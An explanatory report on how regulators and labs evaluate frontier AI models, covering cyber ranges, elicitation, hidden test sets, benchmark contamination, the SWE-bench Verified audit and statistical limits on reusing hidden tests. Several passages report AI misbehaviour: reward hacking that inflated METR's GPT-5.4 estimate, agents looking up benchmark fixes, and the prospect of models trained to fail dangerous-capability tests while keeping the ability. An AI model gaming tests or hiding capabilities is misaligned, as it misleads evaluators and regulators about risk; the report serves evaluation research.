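# Secret and regularly updated test suites for frontier AI models, and whether their results carry over to stronger models

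## What is a regulator's evaluation suite for, and what must it be able to do?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its abilities come from training rather than being programmed one by one, so the company that built it learns what it can do largely by trying it. Since some of those abilities could help a person break into a hospital's network or prepare a pathogen, governments and independent organisations test the strongest models, often before public release. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation suite is the collection of evaluations that one body uses together to judge a model.

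A regulator needs to judge how much a model contributes to a particular route to harm, rather than its general skill. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno frames the question as how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a specified harmful outcome, given the money, staff and tools the actor already has. A single evaluation rarely answers that question. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, found that performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one area does not establish how much help the model would give in the others.

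### From a task to a decision

AISI extensively uses a format called capture the flag, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model has to find it. In a reverse-engineering task, for instance, the flag might be inside a program that comes without its source code, so the model must work out what the program does from the compiled file.

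A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it during a test, which gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on a machine connected to the target and returns the output, and the loop repeats until the model submits the flag or uses up its budget. Testers usually state the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Scoring needs no expert, since it only involves checking whether the submitted text matches the flag.

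A model's output varies from run to run, so testers repeat each task and average the results. In April 2026 they did this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, with five runs of up to 50 million tokens on the harder tasks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. There are 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete one reverse-engineering task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours.

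To base a decision on a percentage of this kind, a regulator also needs a capability threshold. AISI defines this as a specific capability that indicates a potentially severe risk, that testers could test for, and that should trigger certain actions to reduce the risk. The institute says it aims to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and to fix in advance which results count as crossing it. Setting thresholds takes a good deal of practical judgement. For example, Irregular, a firm that tests models for security risks, considers in *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* whether "vulnerability discovery" is one capability or several. It decides based on what testers can measure efficiently and what fits the decision process.

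Testers must also justify what they conclude from a test task about a model's abilities in the real world. To test longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It would not extend that conclusion to well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

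In biology the distance between test and harm is greater, because nobody can safely test whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a weapon. Testers instead use proxies, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. How much a proxy proves has to be established by experiment. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. He also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, which found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. A suite that tested only written protocols would have placed those models nearer to the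 threshold than the laboratory result does, although a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect.

### Who runs the suites, and what depends on the results

Developers test their own models. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, a company usually names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, checks whether a model has them, and uses the result to decide on safeguards or further development. Independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, add a second view. METR mostly develops evaluations of what models can do autonomously. Its policy director, Chris Painter, writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that people often describe the purpose of such tests as setting thresholds that trigger security measures.

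The American government's counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier, bringing the total to five companies. By the autumn the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers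 of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which also lets it run its own evaluations. It is the only one of these bodies that enforces a statute, so the others are regulators only in a loose sense.

In the United States, a bad test result does not legally block a model's release. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the head of the National Security Agency to decide, with the help of a classified benchmark, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. AISI thought the science was too young for its tests to certify a model as safe.

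Results still matter. Developers can use AISI's feedback on specific attacks to strengthen their safeguards, and the American order gives the government a part in choosing who receives a covered model early. Restricted access of this kind already exists. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic widened the release of Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on the day of the order. A regulator that underestimates a model may allow its general release with weak safeguards, while one that overestimates it keeps a useful tool from people such as those who defend hospital networks.

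### Showing that a capability is present, and showing that it is absent

When the model returns the flag, testers know that it can do that task with that harness and budget, unless it saw the answer in training or exploited a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case of reward hacking from METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after human reviewers struck out the successes that came from reward hacking. Reviewers can find such errors by reading what the model did.

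A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may lack the capability or the testers may not have drawn it out. Drawing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, is called elicitation. METR (2024) told testers to separate "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and don't reflect a limit of the model, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. A larger budget alone can improve performance. When AISI raised the allowance on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI advises testers to report a score that is still rising as a lower bound.

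Safeguards can also hide a capability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes an experiment on an older generation of models. OpenAI's o1 complied with 10–15% of dangerous chemistry requests and GPT-4o with 50%, yet both answered 70–75% of the related knowledge questions correctly. A tester who counted refusals as inability would have ranked o1 as much less capable than GPT-4o. Government testers therefore ask for versions without safeguards.

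A model can also fail every attempt in a test by chance. If it succeeds on each attempt independently with probability p, it fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% for every p up to about 26%. Ten failures out of ten are therefore compatible with a model that would succeed one time in four, and an attacker who could afford ten attempts with such a model would very probably succeed at least once.

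A finding that a model lacks a capability can also go out of date. In April 2026 Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had solved it in 3 of 10 attempts by mid-May. The negative finding lasted about a month, whatever had changed between the two rounds. Later, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the capabilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December AISI reported that the same model had solved Zero Energy, its new hardened range, in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's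 *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The findings do not contradict each other, because the targets differed, but readers could not safely have treated Irregular's test result as a general limit of the model.

A regulator that needs to rule out a danger can use a safety buffer, where testers set the alarm at an easier level than the threshold itself so that it goes off while the model is still some distance away. It can also accept a forecast instead of certainty. The forum discussion *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated* describes this as an alternative to strict guarantees, which its author does not expect evaluations to provide. Developers would forecast a range of capabilities and treat a model differently once the 95% upper bound of the range crosses a line agreed in advance. The developers' industry body adds a comparative method, on the reasoning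 that a new model probably poses acceptable risk if it scores consistently lower than an older one that its makers already judged safe to release. This comparison is of little use for a model that is stronger than any before it.

The difficulty of a test affects what its results show about risk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, complained in early 2025 that existing benchmarks could at best rule out serious risks and that the field needed tests that could rule them in. A model that fails an easy test despite good elicitation very likely cannot do the hard and dangerous thing either, but passing the same test shows little. Easy tests therefore stop providing reassurance as models improve and pass them. That leaves hard tasks, where success is alarming but failure might only mean that the testers gave up too soon.

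### Three demands on a suite

The first requirement is that developers cannot train for the test. If they have the tasks and answers, a model can learn them and score higher without becoming more capable. Regulators therefore keep a hidden set, which is test content they withhold from the developers whose models they test. Since the model usually runs on the developer's own computers, secrecy also depends on what the developer records during the test, and AISI has asked for guarantees that developers will log nothing.

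A suite must also stay current. Once the best models score near the maximum, their scores no longer show which is more capable. This is called saturation. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, even under a tight token limit. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, so a stronger model could not score higher than Astra.

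Finally, results must carry over to stronger models. AISI's most thorough tier of testing can take several weeks, and safeguards take time to build, so a regulator who learns only what the current model can do will often learn it late. AISI wrote that even when a model has not crossed a threshold, it is vital to know how close it is. Partial credit helps measure this. On the 32-step test The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. These averages show a trend, whereas pass/fail scoring would have shown only that Opus 4.6 never finished and Mythos Preview finished a few times. Results may also need to carry over from an earlier version of a model to the one released. AISI considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the final one, but said that how similar the two must be is an open scientific question.

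People in the field stated parts of this early. Jono (2024) argued only for secrecy in a short forum post, *Closed-Source Evaluations*. AISI's *Early lessons*, which predates the institute's February 2025 name change, contains all three demands in separate places: the non-logging guarantees, a regular review of whether to change or add to the suite, and the sentence "Evaluations should strive to be predictive." Open Philanthropy's call for proposals brought them closer together. It asked for private test sets and for tasks hard enough to resist saturation, and it described existing evaluations as more like snapshots of present performance than guides to future development.

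Replacing test tasks to guard against leaks makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose that a regulator has 100 secret tasks and this year's model solves 40. Fearing a leak, the regulator writes 100 new ones, and next year's model solves 60. The extra 20 points may come from a better model or from easier tasks, and the regulator can't tell which from the two scores alone. If the regulator had kept the old tasks, the scores would be on one scale, but some of the gain might come from the leak. METR faced the comparison problem when it expanded its task suite and moved to new testing software, and it responded by rerunning models under the new set-up. That works as long as the older models are still available. The alternative is to test the new model on the old tasks, which exposes those tasks to its developer again.

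## How does a published test lose its value?

A benchmark is an evaluation, usually published so that anyone can run it and compare models. Publication lets outsiders check the tasks for errors and repeat the results. It also gives the companies whose models will be tested access to the questions, and often the answers. Contamination, the presence of test content or close copies of it in a model's training data, is the best-known cause of misleading scores, but a developer can also raise a score without contamination.

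### How scores rise without a better model

Developers train language models on text gathered in bulk from the internet, and a published benchmark becomes part of that text. Removing the original file is not enough. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas et al., 2026) points out that people soon copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. A model can also pick up test content when developers train it on the output of another model that has seen the test. If a coding test is built from real bugs, a model can learn the answers without encountering the benchmark, because the software project published its fixes long ago.

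Training on similar tasks is harder to judge. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen 3 school maths questions of one type with a model that has seen 10,000. After 3 questions, the model may still have to work out the next one, but after 10,000 it may only have to complete a familiar pattern. This can happen without any test question leaking, and the practice may have made the model better at maths. The score is misleading only if the improvement is limited to questions of the same type.

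*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured an effect of this kind with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers trained versions of a model on the same budget but with different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a test set that resembles the website's questions, raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra Arena data helped little on other tasks. LMArena, which runs the website, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions, with answers judged by an AI model, so the gain does not show how far the live ranking would move.

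Testing a model on its developer's servers also gives the developer the questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote a private set of maths questions and had to send it to several companies to test their models. They believed that companies typically don't train on such queries, but they held back a few questions as a precaution. If the others leaked, a later model should do better on those than on the ones held back. On Chatbot Arena, a company that serves its own model receives everything users ask it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the questions on the site. They discuss the possibility that companies train on that data, but did not observe it.

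A developer can also raise its published score without seeing any questions, by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Even if the versions are equally good, random error in each score makes the highest one exceed the true value on average, and the gap grows with the number of versions. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 versions scores about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

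Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in 2025. To see how much private testing can raise a score, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance explains the difference, but a company that could publish either score would have picked the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper's simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect, because they give a boost of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

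LMArena replied that the simulated boost depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for. But it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

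New votes correct for luck, but not for a developer choosing the version that best suits Arena voters' tastes. LMArena regards that choice as helping developers find their best model, which is fair if the reader wants to know what the voters prefer. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies on social media skipped the point he found most interesting, that companies could withdraw the other versions without publishing their scores.

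On a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer may prefer a low score, because a high one could delay a release. A developer that knows the tasks could train the model to fail or refuse them while the underlying ability stays in place. A regulator therefore has to worry about leaks that push scores in either direction, whereas most research on contamination looks only for scores that are too high.

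### How testers detect contamination

The oldest method is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. Software looks for long runs of words that appear in both, and developers often delete the matching documents before training. Outsiders can rarely do this because they don't have the training data. The search also misses paraphrases and becomes less accurate as the data grows to trillions of tokens. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, cites a 2024 study of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Models did better on the tasks most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Part of that gap may exist because programming tasks that often appear online are also easier.

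Other methods examine the model rather than the data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CoDeC, a test that uses this tendency. The tester measures the model's confidence on a test item, adds further examples in front of the item, and measures again. The added examples usually raise confidence on unfamiliar material, but on memorised material they disrupt recall and lower it. The contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls. The method needs access to the probabilities, and *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) notes that this rules out most models available only through a company's servers.

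Testers without that access can cut a question down and see whether the model still answers it. *LogitTrace* (2025) reduced one problem to a few keywords, and the model still gave the correct answer with a full written explanation. The keywords did not contain enough information to solve the problem, so the model can't have reached the answer through that explanation. Rephrasing the question had not exposed this, because the model also answered the rephrased version correctly.

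Another way to check for exposure is to compare a model's scores on tasks written before and after its training cut-off, the date when the developer finished collecting its training data. The model cannot have trained on the later tasks, so if it does much better on the earlier ones, exposure is a likely reason. Testers can also hold the tasks fixed and compare models with different cut-offs, as Spörer (2026) did in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* for questions about companies' annual reports. The first comparison can mislead because newer tasks may be harder, and the second because models with later cut-offs are usually better.

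### GSM1k, a freshly written twin

Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, avoided the problem of dates by writing a new test, GSM1k, to match GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human writers saw three GSM8k examples and wrote new problems that needed a specified number of steps, without help from any language model. A separate group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out problems where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then cut these to 1,205 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

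Scores could also fall because the new problems were harder, so the team tested for that in several ways. People shown four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people completed an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8k problems, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8k scored about the same on both sets.

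In the latest version of the paper, the largest drop from GSM8k to GSM1k is 8%, though Al-Lawati and colleagues still cite 13%. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The researchers call this overfitting, which means that a model does better on one particular test than on new questions of the same kind. Overfit models could still do maths. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

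The best models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no overfitting. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations. Strong models may solve such problems whether or not they have seen them, or the leading companies may filter their training data more carefully. They leaned towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The result doesn't show what happens on harder tests, because top models already scored above 95% on GSM8k and remembering answers could hardly improve their scores.

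Leaked questions explained only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8k text tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8k problems but showed minimal overfitting. Math-Shepherd was among the most overfit models, although it gave little sign of having seen the text. The researchers suspected that a later stage of its training had passed on the correct reasoning steps. They added that developers may collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or use benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release, neither of which a search for copied text would detect.

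### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem report and the project's code from before the fix, and it writes a change. Tests that the model does not see then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. Many of the original tasks had faults, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and in August 2024 published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon reported scores on it with almost every major release.

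By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

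An audit of 138 problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. For example, the tests for one task from the project pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a model that fixes the fault with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not requested. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

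The audit covered problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the 500, and there may be more among those o3 solved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Other well-known benchmarks have errors too. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, cite documented error rates of 5% in GSM8k and 6.5% in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions.

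A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. Further gains would come mostly from guessing or remembering details that the task leaves out. OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models this way, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required the parameter `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and an estimate of which software version had introduced it.

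OpenAI then looked for exposure more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 received the task's description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and might have given them away, a second judge checked the strongest cases for hints.

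All three models reproduced material they could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a short piece of a task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the original code. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the problem and the fix from only the task's identification number.

These examples prove that models were exposed to some of the tasks, but not how many. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share for four other models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Human experts revealed each task description piece by piece, without giving the model access to the code, and checked whether it supplied correct details they had not yet disclosed. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, but this figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which it might partly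 guess from how programmers usually name things. On more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled parts of the fix or of the tests, which is much stronger evidence of exposure.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. In November 2026 Epoch AI still listed SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed" but continued to publish results for it. Epoch AI runs 484 of the tasks, blocking internet access and deleting the later project history so that models can't look up the fix. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that coding agents looked up fixes in another benchmark.

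Companies still use SWE-bench. Anthropic reported in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks found signs of memorisation in some of the problems. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic left those problems out of its headline scores, but Ganhotra describes a practice of reporting the scores anyway, with a footnote. He wants every published score to come with a record of which tasks reviewers checked, what they removed and what they did about leaks. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so other testers cannot simply recalculate old scores using only the sound problems.

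### Telling exposure apart from real progress

Models also score higher on old tests because they have become better. The best models did as well on GSM1k, which they could not have seen, as on the public GSM8k, so contamination probably doesn't explain every gain. A rising score on a public benchmark can't show whether contamination or improvement is responsible, since either would raise it. It is more useful to compare the same model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar tests of equal difficulty.

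Chen and colleagues made such a comparison by disguising the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their software reworded the problem description, renamed files and functions throughout the project, reordered the code within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. They ran the project's own tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code still worked and contained the bug. The disguise lowered the four models' success rates by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

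Unfamiliar names could make any task harder, so the researchers applied the same disguise to tasks created after the models' release. Success rates on those tasks held up, although the models needed more steps, so lost familiarity is the most likely cause of the drop on the older tasks. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how software selects code for a model to read, also describes a test from after the training cut-off as the decisive control, even though it found almost no link between a project's popularity and the study's results on SWE-bench Verified.

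The drop of 6.0 to 14.4 points is only a rough measure of cheating or contamination. The disguise hides the project as well as the test, and knowing a popular project well is a real skill that a programmer would also use, so the drop may be too large. It may also be too small, because a model might recognise a disguised task and recall part of the answer. Chen and colleagues tested mostly small, cheap models. The strongest models may rely on memory less, as they did on GSM8k, or remember more because they are larger.

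Verbatim copying is not the main reason for high coding scores in general. *SWE Atlas*, whose tasks also come from public projects, compared agents' code with the original solutions and found far less similarity than copying would produce, though it did not claim that this ruled out contamination. Much of the progress on coding tests is probably real, but exposure to the tests also raises scores by an unknown amount that differs from model to model. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the drops differed by up to 8.4 points, more than the 6 points the best score had gained in the six months before OpenAI's audit. A gap of a few points on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

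### Publishing a test in a form that models cannot learn

OpenAI advises people who publish tests to protect the files with a password, and developers to discard any document that contains a canary string, a unique piece of text that test authors insert to identify the file. These simple precautions depend on everyone who copies the test keeping the protection in place, and on every developer filtering its data.

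Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests as contamination-resistant datasets, which a model can answer but cannot learn from. A model must give roughly the same answers to such a dataset as to the original text. The dataset must also be too difficult or expensive to turn back into text, and testers must be able to convert it for use with other models.

The proposal relies on a difference between training a language model and using one. Training requires the text itself, because the model predicts each token from the tokens before it and the software compares the prediction with the actual token. When a model answers a question, it first converts the question into lists of numbers. It can then produce the answer from the key–value cache, which stores entries for every token at every layer, and the state of the last token just before the final layer. The researchers would publish these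 two sets of numbers instead of the question, together with the correct answer in plain text. A test author would produce the numbers with a widely used "anchor" model, and other developers would translate them mathematically into the form their own models use.

If this worked, outsiders could run a public test without exposing its questions. But the format as the researchers define it would let anyone with the anchor model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) recover the questions word for word. In the first layer of a typical model, the stored value for each token depends only on that token, so someone with the weights could calculate the value for every token in the vocabulary and look up which one matches. Leaving out the first layer would not help, because the model needs the entries from every layer to continue writing. Keeping the anchor model secret would block the lookup,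 but the researchers' translation methods use its weights.

The format also works only for tests with a written question and answer. A cyber range or a software project with a bug must exist as working files that the model can open and change, and anyone who has those files can copy them.

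## How much protection does a hidden test give, and how quickly is it used up?

A hidden test set stays out of the public text that developers train on, but using it can still reveal information to them. A developer may learn its model's score, which reveals little, and statisticians can calculate how much harm this does. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may also see the tasks, which is far more damaging and isn't covered by those calculations.

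### What a score reveals

Suppose a regulator draws n tasks at random from a much larger pool of similar tasks. It uses the share of these tasks that a model solves to estimate the model's true success rate, which is the share of the whole pool that the model would solve. Luck affects the estimate, because the n tasks may happen to suit the model. When many models take the test, luck helps some more than others.

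For k models chosen before anyone sees a score, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. The chance that one model's score misses its true success rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n), and the chance that at least one of k scores does so is at most k times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 500 tasks, 100 models and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(4,000), or about 8.29, and ε is √(8.29/1,000), or about 0.091. The regulator can be at least 95% confident that all 100 scores are within about 9 percentage points of the true success rates. The margin would be about 6 points for one model and 11 points for 10,000, so testing more models adds little to the margin of error.

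The number of tasks matters more. With 95 tasks, the size of AISI's narrow cyber suite, the margin for 100 models would be 21 points. AISI did not draw its tasks at random from a pool, so this figure only illustrates the effect of a small set.

### Models that adapt to earlier scores

The formula no longer holds if a developer uses each score to decide what to submit next. If it keeps every change that raises its score, it selects partly for real improvement and partly for luck on those particular tasks. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit answers many times and see their score after each attempt.

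They describe an attack on a contest with n yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits k lists of random answers, of which about half score 50% or better by chance. The attacker keeps those and builds a final list from their most common answer to each question. Each of the kept lists is right slightly more often than wrong, and the vote adds up their small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n), even though the attacker knows nothing about the subject.

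On a 500-question test, the attack would raise the score to about 60% with 100 random lists of answers and to about 87% with 2,000. Testing 2,000 models chosen in advance, instead of 100, would widen the margin of error only from 9 points to 11. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 questions, using 4,000 of them to calculate the visible score. That score rose well above 50%, but the final list did no better than guessing on the other 8,000 questions.

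This attack would not work on most of a regulator's cyber tasks, because it requires many precise scores and questions that a guesser often gets right. In a capture-the-flag task, a random string almost never matches the hidden flag. A developer could still adapt to the test more slowly by choosing among several versions of a model based on their scores.

### Limiting the feedback

Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, limits how often entrants can submit and, to some extent, how many decimal places they see. Blum and Hardt propose a stricter rule, the Ladder. The software stores an entrant's best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step, the software reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so an entrant with a small, lucky gain learns only that the gain was too small to count.

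The proof that this works relies on counting the possible submissions. An entrant's next submission can depend only on the feedback so far. If only a few sequences of feedback are possible, one can list every possible submission in advance and apply the ordinary formula to the whole list. The Ladder keeps the list short because a score between 0 and 1 can improve by, say, 0.1 only about ten times.

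The same argument applies when a regulator tells a developer only "pass" or "fail". Over ten rounds, the developer could reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 models. With 500 tasks, the margin of error for all of these models is about 10 points, however the developer adapts. For ten models chosen in advance it would be about 8 points, so revealing the ten verdicts adds only about 2 points.

The Ladder's worst-case error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of tasks and grows very slowly with the number of submissions. But the guarantee is weak for small sets. For 100 submissions, even with the best step, Blum and Hardt's formula gives an error of about 42 points with 500 tasks and about 20 points with 4,000. The method did much better in their simulation, which used a version that sets its own step and reports a new score only when the improvement exceeds about one standard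 error, the typical size of a chance difference. Under attack, its error stayed within what luck alone would produce among that many random lists.

An entrant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. This should be less of a problem for a regulator than for a public website, because the regulator usually knows who built each model. But a regulator would need to record every score privately, because the Ladder hides any result below the previous best, and a sudden fall may be a sign that a developer has trained a model to conceal an ability.

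Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed another method, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). A researcher can use one set of data freely but can reach a second, hidden set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each quantity the researcher wants to measure, the program compares the figures from the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the figure from the open set, which the researcher could have calculated anyway. If they disagree, it returns the figure from the hidden set with random noise added.

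The hidden set therefore reveals much less unless the researcher's findings fit only the open data. This protection also runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of these false findings the method can handle grows only with the square of the hidden set's size. A regulator could adapt the idea by publishing a practice set and reporting a model's hidden score only when it differs clearly from the practice score. It would have to make the two sets equally hard, or every model would appear to have overfitted.

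### Evidence from heavily used tests

The formulas describe the worst case. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) measured what happened in practice on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition models. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure for collecting and labelling the images as closely as they could. Models scored 11% to 14% lower on the new images.

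The drop probably came from the new images being a little harder, rather than from overfitting. Researchers built the later models after seeing years of scores on the old test, so overfitting should have made those models' gains smaller on the new images. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) had found a similar pattern on small images, with the best models increasing their lead on the new test.

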